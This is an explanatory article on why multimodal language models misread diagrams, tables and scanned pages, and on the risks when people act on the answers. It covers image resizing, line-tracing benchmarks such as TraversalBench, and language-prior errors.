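# How multimodal language models misread diagrams, tables and scanned pages, and the risk when people act on the answers

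## How a multimodal model reads a page

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. Many papers call it a vision-language model, or VLM. People give these models photographs, scans and drawings and ask questions about them in plain words, such as which valve isolates a pump or what a table gives for March. The model answers in plain words too, but its answer sometimes includes a connection or a number that the page does not show.

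In an invented example, a hotel guest photographs the escape plan on the corridor wall and asks a chatbot for the nearest exit. The chatbot replies, "Turn left and follow the corridor past the lifts. The emergency staircase is at the end, about 20 metres away." The plan does show a staircase there, but it also shows a solid wall across the corridor just before it, because that staircase serves the other wing. The exit the guest can reach is two doors down to the right.

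A misreading is an answer that contradicts what the page shows, whatever the cause. The guest received the worse kind, a silent error, which shows no sign of doubt and looks like a correct answer. If the reply had added that the end of the corridor was hard to make out, it would still have been wrong, but the guest would have had a reason to look again.

### From photograph to text

If the photograph exceeds a size limit, the service shrinks it. Software then cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. In most of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, a patch is 16 pixels on a side (Gemma Team, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Smaller patches keep finer detail but give the model more to process. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this trade-off as a choice of "pixel vocabulary".

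A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector (a long list of numbers). It also uses each patch's position on the grid, and its layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a stretch of corridor can reflect what lies next to it.

Many models then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes merging each 2×2 block into one vector. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes merging 3×3 blocks, which cuts the number of vectors by a factor of nine. A small network called a connector or projector converts the vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language model uses for words. The visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question form a single sequence, which the language model uses to compute probabilities for the next piece of text. The system picks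 a piece, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole process in one line:

$$\mathrm{VLM}(x,\sigma)=\mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{FLAT}(\mathrm{CONN}(\psi(x)),\,\phi(\sigma))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\sigma$ is the question, $\psi$ is the vision encoder and CONN is the connector. $\phi$ turns the question into vectors, FLAT joins the two sequences and LM is the language model. The image appears only once, in the innermost bracket, so the language model has no access to anything $\psi$ and CONN drop unless the surrounding software lets it request a closer crop. In that case the whole calculation runs again on a new $x$.

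Some models, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, have no vision encoder. Gemma 4 uses a single matrix multiplication to convert each 48×48-pixel patch into input for the language model. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without an encoder and found that, without one, the early layers of the language model take over its work. They also note that most current models still have an encoder. Less is publicly known about closed models. Google does not disclose Gemini's architecture (*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, 2026), so applying the account above to Gemini is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

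Other systems extract the text first. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into text, and layout analysis finds the blocks on the page and their reading order. The Qwen Team used such a pipeline to prepare training data. A layout model marked the regions and their reading order, a second model transcribed each region, and software reassembled the transcribed regions with their positions. A language model can then answer from the transcript without processing the image.

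A person can check the transcript against the page and find, for example, an 8 that the OCR software has turned into a 3. But if the hotel's escape plan goes through this pipeline, the output is a list of room numbers and labels with coordinates. The wall across the corridor is missing from the list because it is not text. Extraction can also lose important information from pages that contain only text. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, had models transcribe an image and then work from the transcript alone. Several models could no longer complete programming tasks, probably because the transcript had lost the indentation. A transcript's overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of the accuracy of the answers, and the researchers suspect that a few critical characters matter more than the rest. One digit of a valve number on an equipment drawing would be such a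 character.

### How many pixels a letter gets

An A1 sheet, a common size for technical drawings, is 841 mm wide and 594 mm high. Suppose the lettering is 2.5 mm high and the service reduces the long edge to 1,568 pixels. Each letter then gets

$$2.5 \times \frac{1568}{841} \approx 4.7 \text{ pixels}$$

of height. An 8 needs at least five rows of pixels, three for its strokes and two for the gaps between them. Shades of grey preserve a little more than this count suggests, but at that size 3, 6 and 8 are close to the same smudge.

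Anthropic still publishes a long-edge limit of 1,568 pixels for its older models, but an A1 sheet reaches them at a smaller size. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, every image must also fit a budget of visual tokens, each covering 28×28 pixels. The budget is 1,568 tokens for the older models and 4,784 for Claude 4.7 and later models, whose long-edge limit is 2,576 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* states that the service picks the largest size that satisfies both limits and keeps the image's proportions. An A1 sheet reaches the token limit first, so the older models receive it at 1,308×924 pixels, and the letters shrink to 3.9 pixels.

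OpenAI divides images into 32-pixel patches. For GPT-6 Astra, the "high" setting allows up to 2,500 patches, while "original" keeps the image at full size up to 30,000 patches. Google's *Media resolution* gives Gemini 4's limits only in tokens, with a default of 1,120 per image and a maximum of 2,240. These limits can't be converted to pixels, but they can be used to calculate the area of paper each token covers. The table applies the limits published as of December 2026 to one A1 sheet.

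| Service and setting | Sheet after resizing | Height of 2.5 mm lettering | Paper behind one patch or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, older models | 1,308 × 924 px | 3.9 px | 18 × 18 mm |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.7 and later | 2,296 × 1,622 px | 6.8 px | 10 × 10 mm |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,888 × 1,333 px | 5.6 px | 14 × 14 mm |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, "original" | at most about 6,570 × 4,640 px | 19.5 px | 4 × 4 mm |
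| Google, Gemini 4, default for images | no pixel size published | – | 21 × 21 mm |
| Google, Gemini 4, highest setting | no pixel size published | – | 15 × 15 mm |

The same drawing can reach one model with legible lettering and another with blurred lettering, and the user may not know which has happened. Anthropic accepts uploads of up to 8,000 pixels a side. At that width the lettering is 24 pixels high and sharp on the user's screen, but the newest Claude models work from a version in which it is 6.8 pixels high. Defaults also change between generations. If a developer leaves OpenAI's setting on automatic, GPT-5.4 applies "high" and GPT-6 Astra applies "original". A scan at 150 dots per inch therefore reaches GPT-5.4 with letters 5.6 pixels high and GPT-6 Astra with letters nearly 15 pixels high. At 200 dots per inch the sheet needs 30,429 patches, and OpenAI's interface returns an error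 instead of an answer.

PDF files carry a further risk because Gemini 4 by default uses 560 tokens for a page of any size. Google advises that using more rarely helps with standard documents. But an A1 drawing saved as a single page has eight times the area of an A4 letter, so each token covers about 30×30 mm of paper.

The hotel plan is easier to read. ISO's *Safety identification* (2020) sets minimum sizes for escape plans: normally A3 for the sheet, 2 mm for lettering, 0.6 mm for the thickness of partition walls and 0.15 mm for the finest details. If the guest crops the photograph to the edges of an A3 plan, a recent Claude model receives about 5.5 pixels per millimetre. At the minimum sizes, lettering is then 11 pixels high and a partition is 3 pixels thick, while the finest lines are less than one pixel thick. If the guest stands further back, so that the plan fills half the width of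 the frame, all of these figures halve. The wall across the corridor would probably still be visible after resizing, but a thin line marking a door might be lost.

### Four ways to the same wrong answer

The guest's wrong directions could have come from any of four failures, and the reply would read the same in each case.

Resizing may have removed the detail. If the wall has blended into the background before the software cuts the image into patches, no later stage can recover it.

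A detail such as a wall may also survive in the pixels but be missing from the visual tokens. Encoders learn to keep what was useful in training, and merging packs several patches into one vector. Li and colleagues looked for losses at the connector by training a second network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. They took poor reconstruction as a sign that information had become hard to recover. In one of their examples, LLaVA, an early open model, is asked for the fifth number in a photograph and wrongly answers 18. Several of the worst-rebuilt patches were in the part of the photograph that held the answer. This is suggestive but not proof, because a vector can change a great deal without becoming less useful. The connector in Qwen2.5-VL almost completely changed which images counted as similar, yet its output was better than its input for matching photographs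 of birds.

The tokens may also have carried the wall while the answer took no account of it. Grounding is the dependence of an answer on the relevant part of the image, and Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, turns it into a practical question: would the answer change if that part were missing? Blur the end of the corridor, ask again, and if the reply is still "turn left", the first reply was poorly grounded. Zhang found many cases in which the encoder registered such a blur and the answer stayed put. What fills the gap is often a language prior, the model's expectation of what a page will say before it has looked, and *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that the image can lose to such an expectation even when the model has encoded it well. Corridors usually do end in staircases. For the same reason a poorly grounded answer can be right by luck, and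 a well-grounded one can still be wrong if the photograph is bad. (Some papers also use "grounding" for the task of drawing a box around a named object, which is a different thing.)

Finally, the model may read everything correctly and then reason badly. It might pick the staircase that is closest in a straight line without checking whether a person can walk there. Sun and colleagues gave models the same questions as typed text and as images. With images, the models wrote much shorter answers and left out the reasoning steps, and the researchers attribute most of the extra mistakes to this rather than to misreading. Their images contained mainly printed text, which is easier to read than a floor plan, so misreading may well account for a different share of the mistakes with drawings.

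A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these happened, but researchers can learn more from a large set of them. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with the $n$ questions that a model gets wrong. A stronger model, which has not seen the questions, writes a detailed description of each image, and the original model tries again with the help of that description. The errors this corrects form a set $P$. The original model then describes each image, and the stronger model answers from that description alone. The errors this corrects form a set $R$, which includes only questions that the stronger model can also answer from the image itself. The share of errors that better perception would fix is $|P|/n$, and the share that better reasoning would fix is $|R|/n$. The two shares need not add up to one, because some errors are corrected by both methods and others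 by neither.

Yang and colleagues found that one model can fail a task because of perception and another can fail the same task because of reasoning, so a diagnosis made on one model does not carry over to another. Their method is limited for diagrams because it counts detail as a perception failure whether it was lost, never encoded or ignored. It also converts the image into a written description, which probably works better for a street scene than for a maze. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) instead separates failures of grounding, of reasoning and of reading an object's attributes from cases where a language prior dominates. All four arise inside the model, so this scheme has no category for detail that resizing removed before the image reached the model.

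Any such count depends on what the scorer treats as wrong. This is obvious when the question is which way to turn, but a reply to "list every valve between the tank and the pump" can be mostly right. Under the strict rule, called exact match, an answer counts as right only if every element is right, so long answers score badly. A model that gets each valve right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a fully correct list of 20 valves only about two times in three, since $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Exact match is appropriate for someone about to open the pump, because a single missed valve can leave the line under pressure.

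## Locating things and following lines in a diagram

A model has to follow the pipe to list the valves between a tank and a pump. If it strays onto a neighbouring pipe, everything it lists from there on is wrong, so its mistakes are not independent.

Naming an object is easier than tracing a connection because the evidence is in one place. The vectors for the few patches that contain a pump symbol are usually enough to recognise it. To tell that the pump connects to a particular tank, the model has to use all the patches along the pipe in order, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Judging position is a smaller version of the same problem, since "left of" is a relation between two places.

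People also trace lines step by step, and *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological experiments in which tracing became harder as curves grew longer or more cluttered. But a person can keep their place with a finger, while a language model mostly does so in words, and a phrase such as "the line then curves down to the left" may fit several lines on the page. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why errors build up over successive steps in tasks such as mazes.

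### One wrong turn at a crossing

Suppose two pipes cross once on a drawing. The first runs from tank T1 through valves A and B, over the crossing, then through C, D and E to pump P1. The second runs from tank T2 through F and G, over the same crossing, then through H, J and K to pump P2. If a user asks what lies on the line from T1, the right answer is A, B, C, D, E and P1.

Four arms meet at the crossing. If the model follows the wrong one out, it answers A, B, H, J, K, P2, so one mistake makes four of the six items wrong. This answer scores zero by exact match and 33% item by item. It also looks plausible, because every label is on the drawing, the last four follow one another along a pipe, and the line ends at a pump.

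If the pipes crossed a second time, another wrong turn would put the model back on the first pipe. It would then name the right pump after listing some wrong valves. Say the model leaves each crossing correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. After $k$ crossings of the same two pipes, the chances are

$$P(\text{whole route right}) = p^k, \qquad P(\text{right pump}) = \frac{1+(2p-1)^k}{2}$$

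With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 6$, the model gets the whole route right 53% of the time and identifies the correct pump 63% of the time. A test that scores only the endpoint therefore slightly overstates how well the model traces the route.

### Simple shapes in 2024

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) made the weakness widely known with BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that need almost no knowledge. Models had to judge whether two circles overlap, count how often two lines cross, and identify which letter of a word has a red oval around it. They also had to count overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the single-coloured routes between two stations on a toy metro map.

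Four commercial models averaged 58.1%, while the researchers expected people to score 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 77.8%, and GPT-4o scored 50.2%. On the metro maps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% with one path per station, 58% with two and 23% with three. Models that misidentified the circled letter tended to name a neighbouring one, and most models did better when the letters or shapes were farther apart.

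Those scores are out of date, but one experiment from the paper still helps explain misreadings. It tested whether the encoder had lost the detail or the language model had failed to use it. For two small open models, Phi-3.5 and a version of LLaVA-OneVision, the researchers averaged the encoder's vectors over each image and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to answer the question from that average alone. If a probe succeeds, the vectors must contain the information in an accessible form.

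The probes scored at least 99.4% on both questions tested, the overlapping circles and the number of crossings, before and after the connector. The complete models scored 73% and 84% on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the crossings, where guessing would get 33%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the language model receives the information it needs but fails to turn it into the right words. In the hotel example, information about the wall would have reached the language model without changing its reply.

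The comparison is a little unfair to the complete models, because each probe was trained on thousands of pictures for the one question it had to answer. Neither question involves following a line from one end to the other.

### TraversalBench

*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, April 2026) tests line-following in a way that depends very little on reading skill or general knowledge. Each image contains one continuous line made of straight segments, with a coloured marker at every corner. The prompt gives the starting marker and the exact number of markers, and the model lists the markers in order along the line.

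The researchers controlled four factors:

- the number of times the line crosses itself, from 0 to 12
- its tortuosity, which is its length divided by the straight distance between its ends, from 1 to 9
- the number of corners
- confounding lines, which are grey spurs near the path that the prompt tells the model to ignore

The base set has 6,192 images without confounding lines, and a second set has 6,200 images with them. The models scored as follows on the base set.

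| Model | Whole path right (exact match) | Markers right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automatic reasoning | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% | 41.9% |

Errors compound from step to step, as with the list of 20 valves. When a path has 13 markers and the first is given, a model that finds each next marker 98.4% of the time completes 82% of paths, while one that finds it 84.3% of the time completes 13%.

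That calculation spreads the errors evenly along the path, but they actually cluster at crossings. In the researchers' pooled analysis, crossings lowered per-marker accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, depending on how many there were. Winding lowered it by 2 to 14 points and extra corners by 2 to 6. On paths that cross themselves, GPT-5.4 got every marker correct up to the first crossing 96.6% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on low reasoning did so 98.5% of the time. Accuracy then dropped sharply at the crossing. Weaker models dropped further and often never recovered. So the better models can follow a line, but they make mistakes when choosing which arm of a crossing to take, as in the example with the two pipes.

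Claude Opus 4.6 also made more errors on the part of a path before its first crossing. It got 74.9% of these stretches right, compared with 87.1% of equally long stretches on paths with no crossings. A tangled picture may be harder to read everywhere, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The grey spurs had a weaker effect. Accuracy fell a little at the first spur and kept declining as the model passed more of them. On a crowded drawing, this could matter as much as one bad crossing, because a long pipe may run past dozens of other lines.

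Models showed a reading-order bias on a separate set of regular paths. They did better on paths that ran from left to right, like English text, than on paths that ran from right to left, and they did worst on paths that ran down columns starting from the right. Across the set, GPT-5.4 named 98.7% of the markers correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 named 63.9%. Crossings lowered accuracy almost as much after the researchers adjusted for direction, so the bias does not account for the main result.

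### Lines that never cross

Models may struggle whenever lines run close together, with crossings only the extreme case. Hong and colleagues drew wires that never crossed, running from a circuit board to various components. They put coloured dots along each wire and asked models to list the dots in order. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 76.7% of the wires fully right, while GPT-5.4 got 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 12.5%. In 40% to 54% of the errors, the model jumped to an adjacent wire and continued along it.

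This seems to conflict with TraversalBench, where GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on stretches without a crossing. The likely explanation is that Petrova and colleagues kept separate parts of the path a minimum distance apart. Hong and colleagues tested the effect of closeness directly by winding a single spiral of fixed length, with eight dots, more and more tightly. GPT-5.4 fell from 94.7% on the loosest spirals to 20.3% on the tightest, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.0% to 48.3%. People went from 100% to 98.6%. Doubling the resolution helped little, so detail lost in resizing was not the cause.

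The researchers also probed the encoder of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and their result complicates the one from 2024. They trained two probes on the vector for the patch under the current dot, one to name that dot's colour and the other to name the colour of the next dot on the line. The first probe was always right, while the second was right 57.0% of the time when the line was alone, 48.4% with one other line nearby and 36.6% with two. The model's tracing accuracy in the same three conditions was 100%, 98% and 28%.

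So the information about where a line goes next is already getting weaker inside the encoder, whereas Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had found the encoder's information intact. Both findings can be true, because the 2024 probes used the average of the whole image to answer a question about the whole image. An encoder can represent that two lines cross without representing, at each point on a line, where that line leads. The newer probe also misses some information. With the line alone, it scored only 57%, yet the model traced the line perfectly, so the model must have been getting the continuation from somewhere other than the one vector the probe used.

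Larger encoders hardly helped. Neither did written instructions for tracing lines, including instructions the models wrote themselves, which closely matched what a person would advise.

### More reasoning, with mixed results

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning sometimes helps them follow lines. It did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro on TraversalBench, where the automatic setting used an average of 1,527 reasoning tokens, compared with 663 for the low setting, and scored slightly worse.

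Petrova and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons at length, on 480 of the hardest images. GPT-5.4 answered every time and was right on 47.3% of the images. GPT-5.4 Pro answered on only 60.4% of the images, and on only one in eight in the hardest group. It was right in 95.2% of the answers it gave, or 57.5% of all images. The researchers treat the missing answers as a loss of reliability. For someone about to act on the answer, the result looks more like a gain, because wrong answers fell from about 53% of all images to about 3%, and a missing answer can't mislead anyone. The prompt told the model to guess if unsure, so the missing answers were not deliberate abstentions. They probably came from exhausted reasoning budgets.

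On the tightest spirals, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 55.5 points, while most other models gained little. GPT-5.4 used nearly seven times as many reasoning tokens there as on the loosest spirals. It followed the line from dot to dot in its reasoning on loose spirals, but on tight ones it tried to reconstruct the shape from its rings. That can work because spirals are regular. Pipes in plant drawings turn wherever the building requires, so the gain may not carry over to tracing pipes that cross.

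### Models of late 2026

*Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 on curves that cross but never branch, using 120 images at each level of difficulty.

| Model | 3 curves | 4–5 curves | 6–7 curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.7% | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.7% | 29.2% | 3.3% |

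Seven curves is few for a technical drawing. The researchers then modified a small open model so it could bring pieces of the encoded image back into its reasoning as needed. It scored 72.5% overall, ahead of GPT-5.5's 68.9%, but they had trained it on 40,000 pictures of this kind.

Liu and colleagues went further and let a model place marks along the line in its own visual tokens before answering. When they supplied perfectly placed marks, it answered 99.8% of line-tracing questions correctly. Those marks already trace the line, so the result mainly shows that reading off a traced line is easy. Colour also helps. In the string puzzles of *Where To Look?* (2026), a model failed with only two interleaved strings of the same colour and did better when the colours differed. In *TRACE* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2 and the image model Nano Banana Pro also failed on single-coloured cables, and both often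 invented stretches of cable or lost real ones.

GPT-6 Astra is a clear improvement on earlier models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models in September 2026 on 55 benchmarks, including BlindTest. Astra scored 96.0% on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, against 95.8% for people, 89.1% for Qwen 3.8-Max and 79.3% for Claude Fable 5. These scores pool different tasks, so they don't show how well Astra follows one line among many. In January 2026, *BabyVision* (2026) reported 49.7% for the best model on a broad set of visual puzzles, against 94.1% for adults. Scores on its line-tracing puzzles were very uneven, with Gemini 3 Pro at 83.3% and most other models at zero, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

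A test from November 2026 suggests that paths remain a weak spot even for Astra. In *Seeing the Invisible*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models city maps with radio transmitters. Astra picked the area with the best coverage about 95% of the time. When asked whether a signal could reach a given point directly or by bouncing off a single wall, Astra was right 76.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 64.7%, while guessing would get 50%. The model has to work out the path because the map doesn't show it, so this is harder than following a pipe and closer to judging whether a person can walk from one room to another. After training, a small open model judged coverage nearly as well as the leading models but answered "no" to every question about a path.

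### Left, right and the viewer's position

Telling a hotel guest to "turn left" is correct only if the guest is facing the way the model assumed. Left and right also swap when a technician stands behind a machine that the drawing shows from the front. To answer well, a model has to locate the objects in the diagram and then work out where they are from the person's position.

*Beyond Recognition* (2025) tested these abilities separately, using photographs of LEGO figures. Nine models named the objects almost perfectly but did much worse at locating them, and also struggled to judge how the objects looked from the figure's position. Researchers have since built much broader tests, such as SpinBench, which has 51 perspective-taking tasks that involve shifting, rotating and choosing views, according to *CVT-Bench* (2026).

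Newer models still make mistakes when working out a layout from a picture. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% on 600 questions about three-dimensional relations when it worked from the image, and 95.5% when it received ground coordinates as text instead of the image. It could mostly reason about the layout once it had one, but getting the layout from the picture was harder.

*Same Space or Not* (2026) used sets of four views in which one view contradicts the others. People found the odd one 83.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7%. Astra's accuracy depended heavily on the type of contradiction. It caught 92.1% of the cases where two objects had swapped places, 27.2% where an object had moved and 7.2% where an object had turned. Picking a view at random would be right 25% of the time, so something in the pictures was probably drawing the model to the wrong view when an object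 had turned. A model can detect a swap by naming the object in each place, but a turned object keeps the same name and place.

### Turned and noisy images

People photograph drawings sideways, and scanners store pages upside down. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested nine open models on pictures whose meaning changes when they are rotated 180 degrees. The models had trouble working out what the rotated picture would show, and even had trouble choosing it from a set of candidates.

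*When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) rotated photographs by 90 degrees and asked models about relations between the objects in them. On MMRel, one of its three question sets, GPT-5.1's score fell from 89.8% to 58.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90.9% to 53.3%. Losses on the other two sets were mostly smaller. On R-Bench, for example, GPT-5.1 lost under 2 points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27.

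Part of this drop comes from the scoring. If a cup stands to the left of a plate, a quarter turn clockwise puts it above the plate, and a model that says the cup is not on the left is correct about the image as shown. The researchers count that answer as an error because they compare every answer with the upright photograph, arguing that people turn the picture back in their heads. That is reasonable for photographs, and someone who asks about a sideways drawing also wants the upright answer. But the measured drop includes both misreadings and literal readings of the turned image.

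Telling GPT-5.1 about the rotation barely helped, but turning the image back brought its score almost back to normal. A small orientation detector recognised the rotation in more than 99% of cases, and after correction GPT-5.1 scored 73.8% on multiple-choice questions about position, compared with 74.1% for photographs that had never been turned. So rotating a sideways drawing is much better than explaining the rotation in the prompt.

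Noise did less damage overall, though it affected position questions most. Moderate blur lowered GPT-5.1's score on those questions from 74.1% to 62.2%, but its score on questions about actions fell only from 95.4% to 92.0%. Shin and colleagues also report that noise lowered scores on R-Bench by 9 to 12 points and that cleaning up the images did not reverse the losses. However, they appear to have measured those losses from the wrong baseline, GPT-5.1's 89.8% on MMRel. The model scored 80.2% on clean R-Bench images, and compared with that, blur did not lower the score and the worst distortion reduced it by about 2 points.

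## Answering from expectation instead of the image

When a model loses track of a pipe where lines cross in a diagram, or receives a label too blurred to read, it usually answers anyway, often with whatever such pages normally contain. This expectation is called the language prior. It can make the answer right or wrong, depending on how strong it is compared with the evidence in the image.

### How the usual label wins

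Suppose a valve on a drawing is labelled either NO, for normally open, or NC, for normally closed. The photograph of the drawing is blurred, and it is hard to tell whether the second letter is an O or a C. Suppose also that 99 out of 100 valves in this position are normally open, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of NO.

The smudge enters the calculation as a likelihood ratio, which compares how often each label would produce a smudge like this one. If an NC would produce it ten times as often as an NO, the ratio for NO is 1/10. Bayes' rule then gives

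$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = 99 \times \frac{1}{10} = 9.9$$

The image favours NC by 10 to 1, yet NO still wins by 9.9 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

This is sound reasoning. Suppose 990 of 1,000 such valves are NO and 10 are NC, and the smudge appears on 5% of the NO labels and 50% of the NC labels. It then appears on about 50 NO valves and 5 NC valves. Someone who answers "normally open" for every smudged label is right about 91% of the time, but misreads all five of the unusual NC valves. The answer "normally open" also doesn't indicate the 9% chance that it is wrong.

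The result can still be bad if the prior doesn't suit the page. A model learns its expectations from a huge number of documents, few or none of which come from the plant in question. If half the valves in that plant are normally closed, the prior odds are even, and the same smudge makes the odds 10 to 1 in favor of NC. People may also be more likely to ask about a drawing when something on it looks odd, which would give models a disproportionate share of unusual pages.

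A model can also give the image too little weight. A sharp photograph might favour NC by 1,000 to 1, which should outweigh the prior and leave NC ahead by about 10 to 1. But if the model effectively uses the square root of that likelihood ratio, the 1,000 shrinks to about 32 and NO wins by about 3 to 1, even though the label is easy to read. Language models don't explicitly calculate like this, but it is a useful way to think about their errors on clear images.

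### Answering without reading the arrows

A model can often answer questions about a diagram of a familiar subject without tracing the connections. *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared synthetic diagrams with real ones. Each synthetic diagram showed two to nine random things with arrows between random pairs, so a gorilla might be connected to a clock. The 1,001 real diagrams came from six sciences and included food webs. Multiple-choice questions covered both the things shown (entities) and the connections between them (relations).

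They ran the tests between June and September 2024, so the scores are history, but the pattern is informative.

| Task | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: recognise a labelled entity | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| Synthetic: find the connected pair, random arrows | 58.9% | 76.6% |
| Synthetic: find the connected pair, arrows between related things | 70.9% | 82.8% |
| Real: relation question that needs no background knowledge | 60.0% | 73.9% |
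| Real: relation question that needs background knowledge | 68.7% | 84.1% |

The models did better on questions such as which creature preys on krill than on questions about which boxes an arrow joins, although the first kind should be harder because it requires some biology as well as reading the arrow. Presumably the models could use background knowledge that fish eat krill to answer without reading the arrow.

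The synthetic diagrams test this explanation more cleanly. When the researchers drew arrows only between things with related meanings, the models became 12 points better at finding the connected pair but hardly improved at counting connections (52.6% to 53.3%). This fits the explanation, because the models can use general knowledge to guess which things are connected, but not how many arrows someone drew. If the new diagrams had just been easier to read, counting should have improved too.

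Hou and colleagues also erased every arrow from one food web. GPT-4o still gave fish as the predator of krill and six as the number of food chains. It gave the same two answers when the researchers redrew the arrows at random. Fish was still an acceptable answer to the first question, but the correct number of chains was now four. This example covers one diagram and one model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

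### Recognising a diagram and understanding it

A model may also do well on a diagram because it saw that picture in training. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this kind of recognition from comprehension. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, which models have probably seen, and kept 1,500 for testing. Gemini broke each diagram down into simple facts of the form "A is connected to B". The researchers then presented the same content as the original diagram, as a plain graph drawn from the facts, and as sentences. They averaged the scores of fifteen open models on each format.

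| Presentation | Recognising elements | Understanding relations | Linking to background knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Plain graph | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| Sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

Models scored about 2 points higher on the cluttered originals than on the plain graphs, which should be easier to read. Chi and colleagues attribute this to memorised pictures, but the graphs may simply have left out information. Four people checked a sample of 300 diagrams and judged the list of facts incomplete for 14% to 29% of them, depending on the checker.

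The researchers estimated the effect of recalled knowledge at about 5 points, because models did worse at recognising elements than at supposedly harder tasks. In one case, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama mistook a scatter plot for a line graph but described its trends correctly. However, recognition also scored lowest when models were given sentences instead of diagrams. The gap was about 2 points with sentences and nearly 6 with the original diagrams, so the questions themselves may account for roughly a third of the gap seen with diagrams.

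The largest effect, about 15 points, came from clues in the wording of the questions and answer options. When Chi and colleagues replaced the diagrams with blank images, the models still beat the 25% expected from guessing, and some did about as well as they had with the diagrams. This happened even though the researchers had tried to filter out questions that a model could answer without the image. Larger models relied on these clues somewhat less.

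A good score on familiar diagrams is therefore weak evidence that a model can read unfamiliar ones. The blank-image result supports this more strongly than the other two comparisons, because a blank image contains nothing to read.

### Text that turns into a likelier word

For *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), Liu, Shu and colleagues edited photographs of signs, changing "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". Models still read the original words. This is harmless and arguably helpful on a motel sign, but on an equipment drawing, one letter at the end of a pump's number may be all that distinguishes it from the pump beside it.

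The researchers built a test of 1,730 samples that concentrates on text that is hard to guess from meaning, such as isolated numbers and incomplete words. GPT-4o scored 45.3 and people scored 96.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and invented text. Some of the images were also partly covered or low in contrast, so answering from expectation does not explain the whole gap.

Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right and wrong text at each layer of the language model to find where the right text was lost. Some intermediate layers gave the right text a higher probability even though the final answer was wrong. Layers that gave more attention to the part of the image containing the text were less likely to favour the wrong word. The researchers then mixed a little of the output from the layer with the most attention to that area into the final layer, which raised the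 score of a small Qwen2.5-VL model from 48.3 to 53.8. So the model contained some usable information that was not reaching its answers, although the modest gain leaves most of its errors unexplained.

### Familiar pictures with one thing changed

Altering a familiar picture is a direct way to test whether a model answers from the image or from expectation. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from the first half of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on pictures of animals with an extra leg, the Adidas logo with an extra stripe, and game boards with a row or column added or removed. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, where 75.70% of their answers matched what the usual version would show. They scored 2.26% on the altered game boards.

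An expectation can also come from the page itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, models were right 22.44% of the time, and more than half of the wrong answers gave the number that fit the pattern. The models could not have memorised these grids. They might make the same mistake on a technical page with one odd entry in a long row of regular ones.

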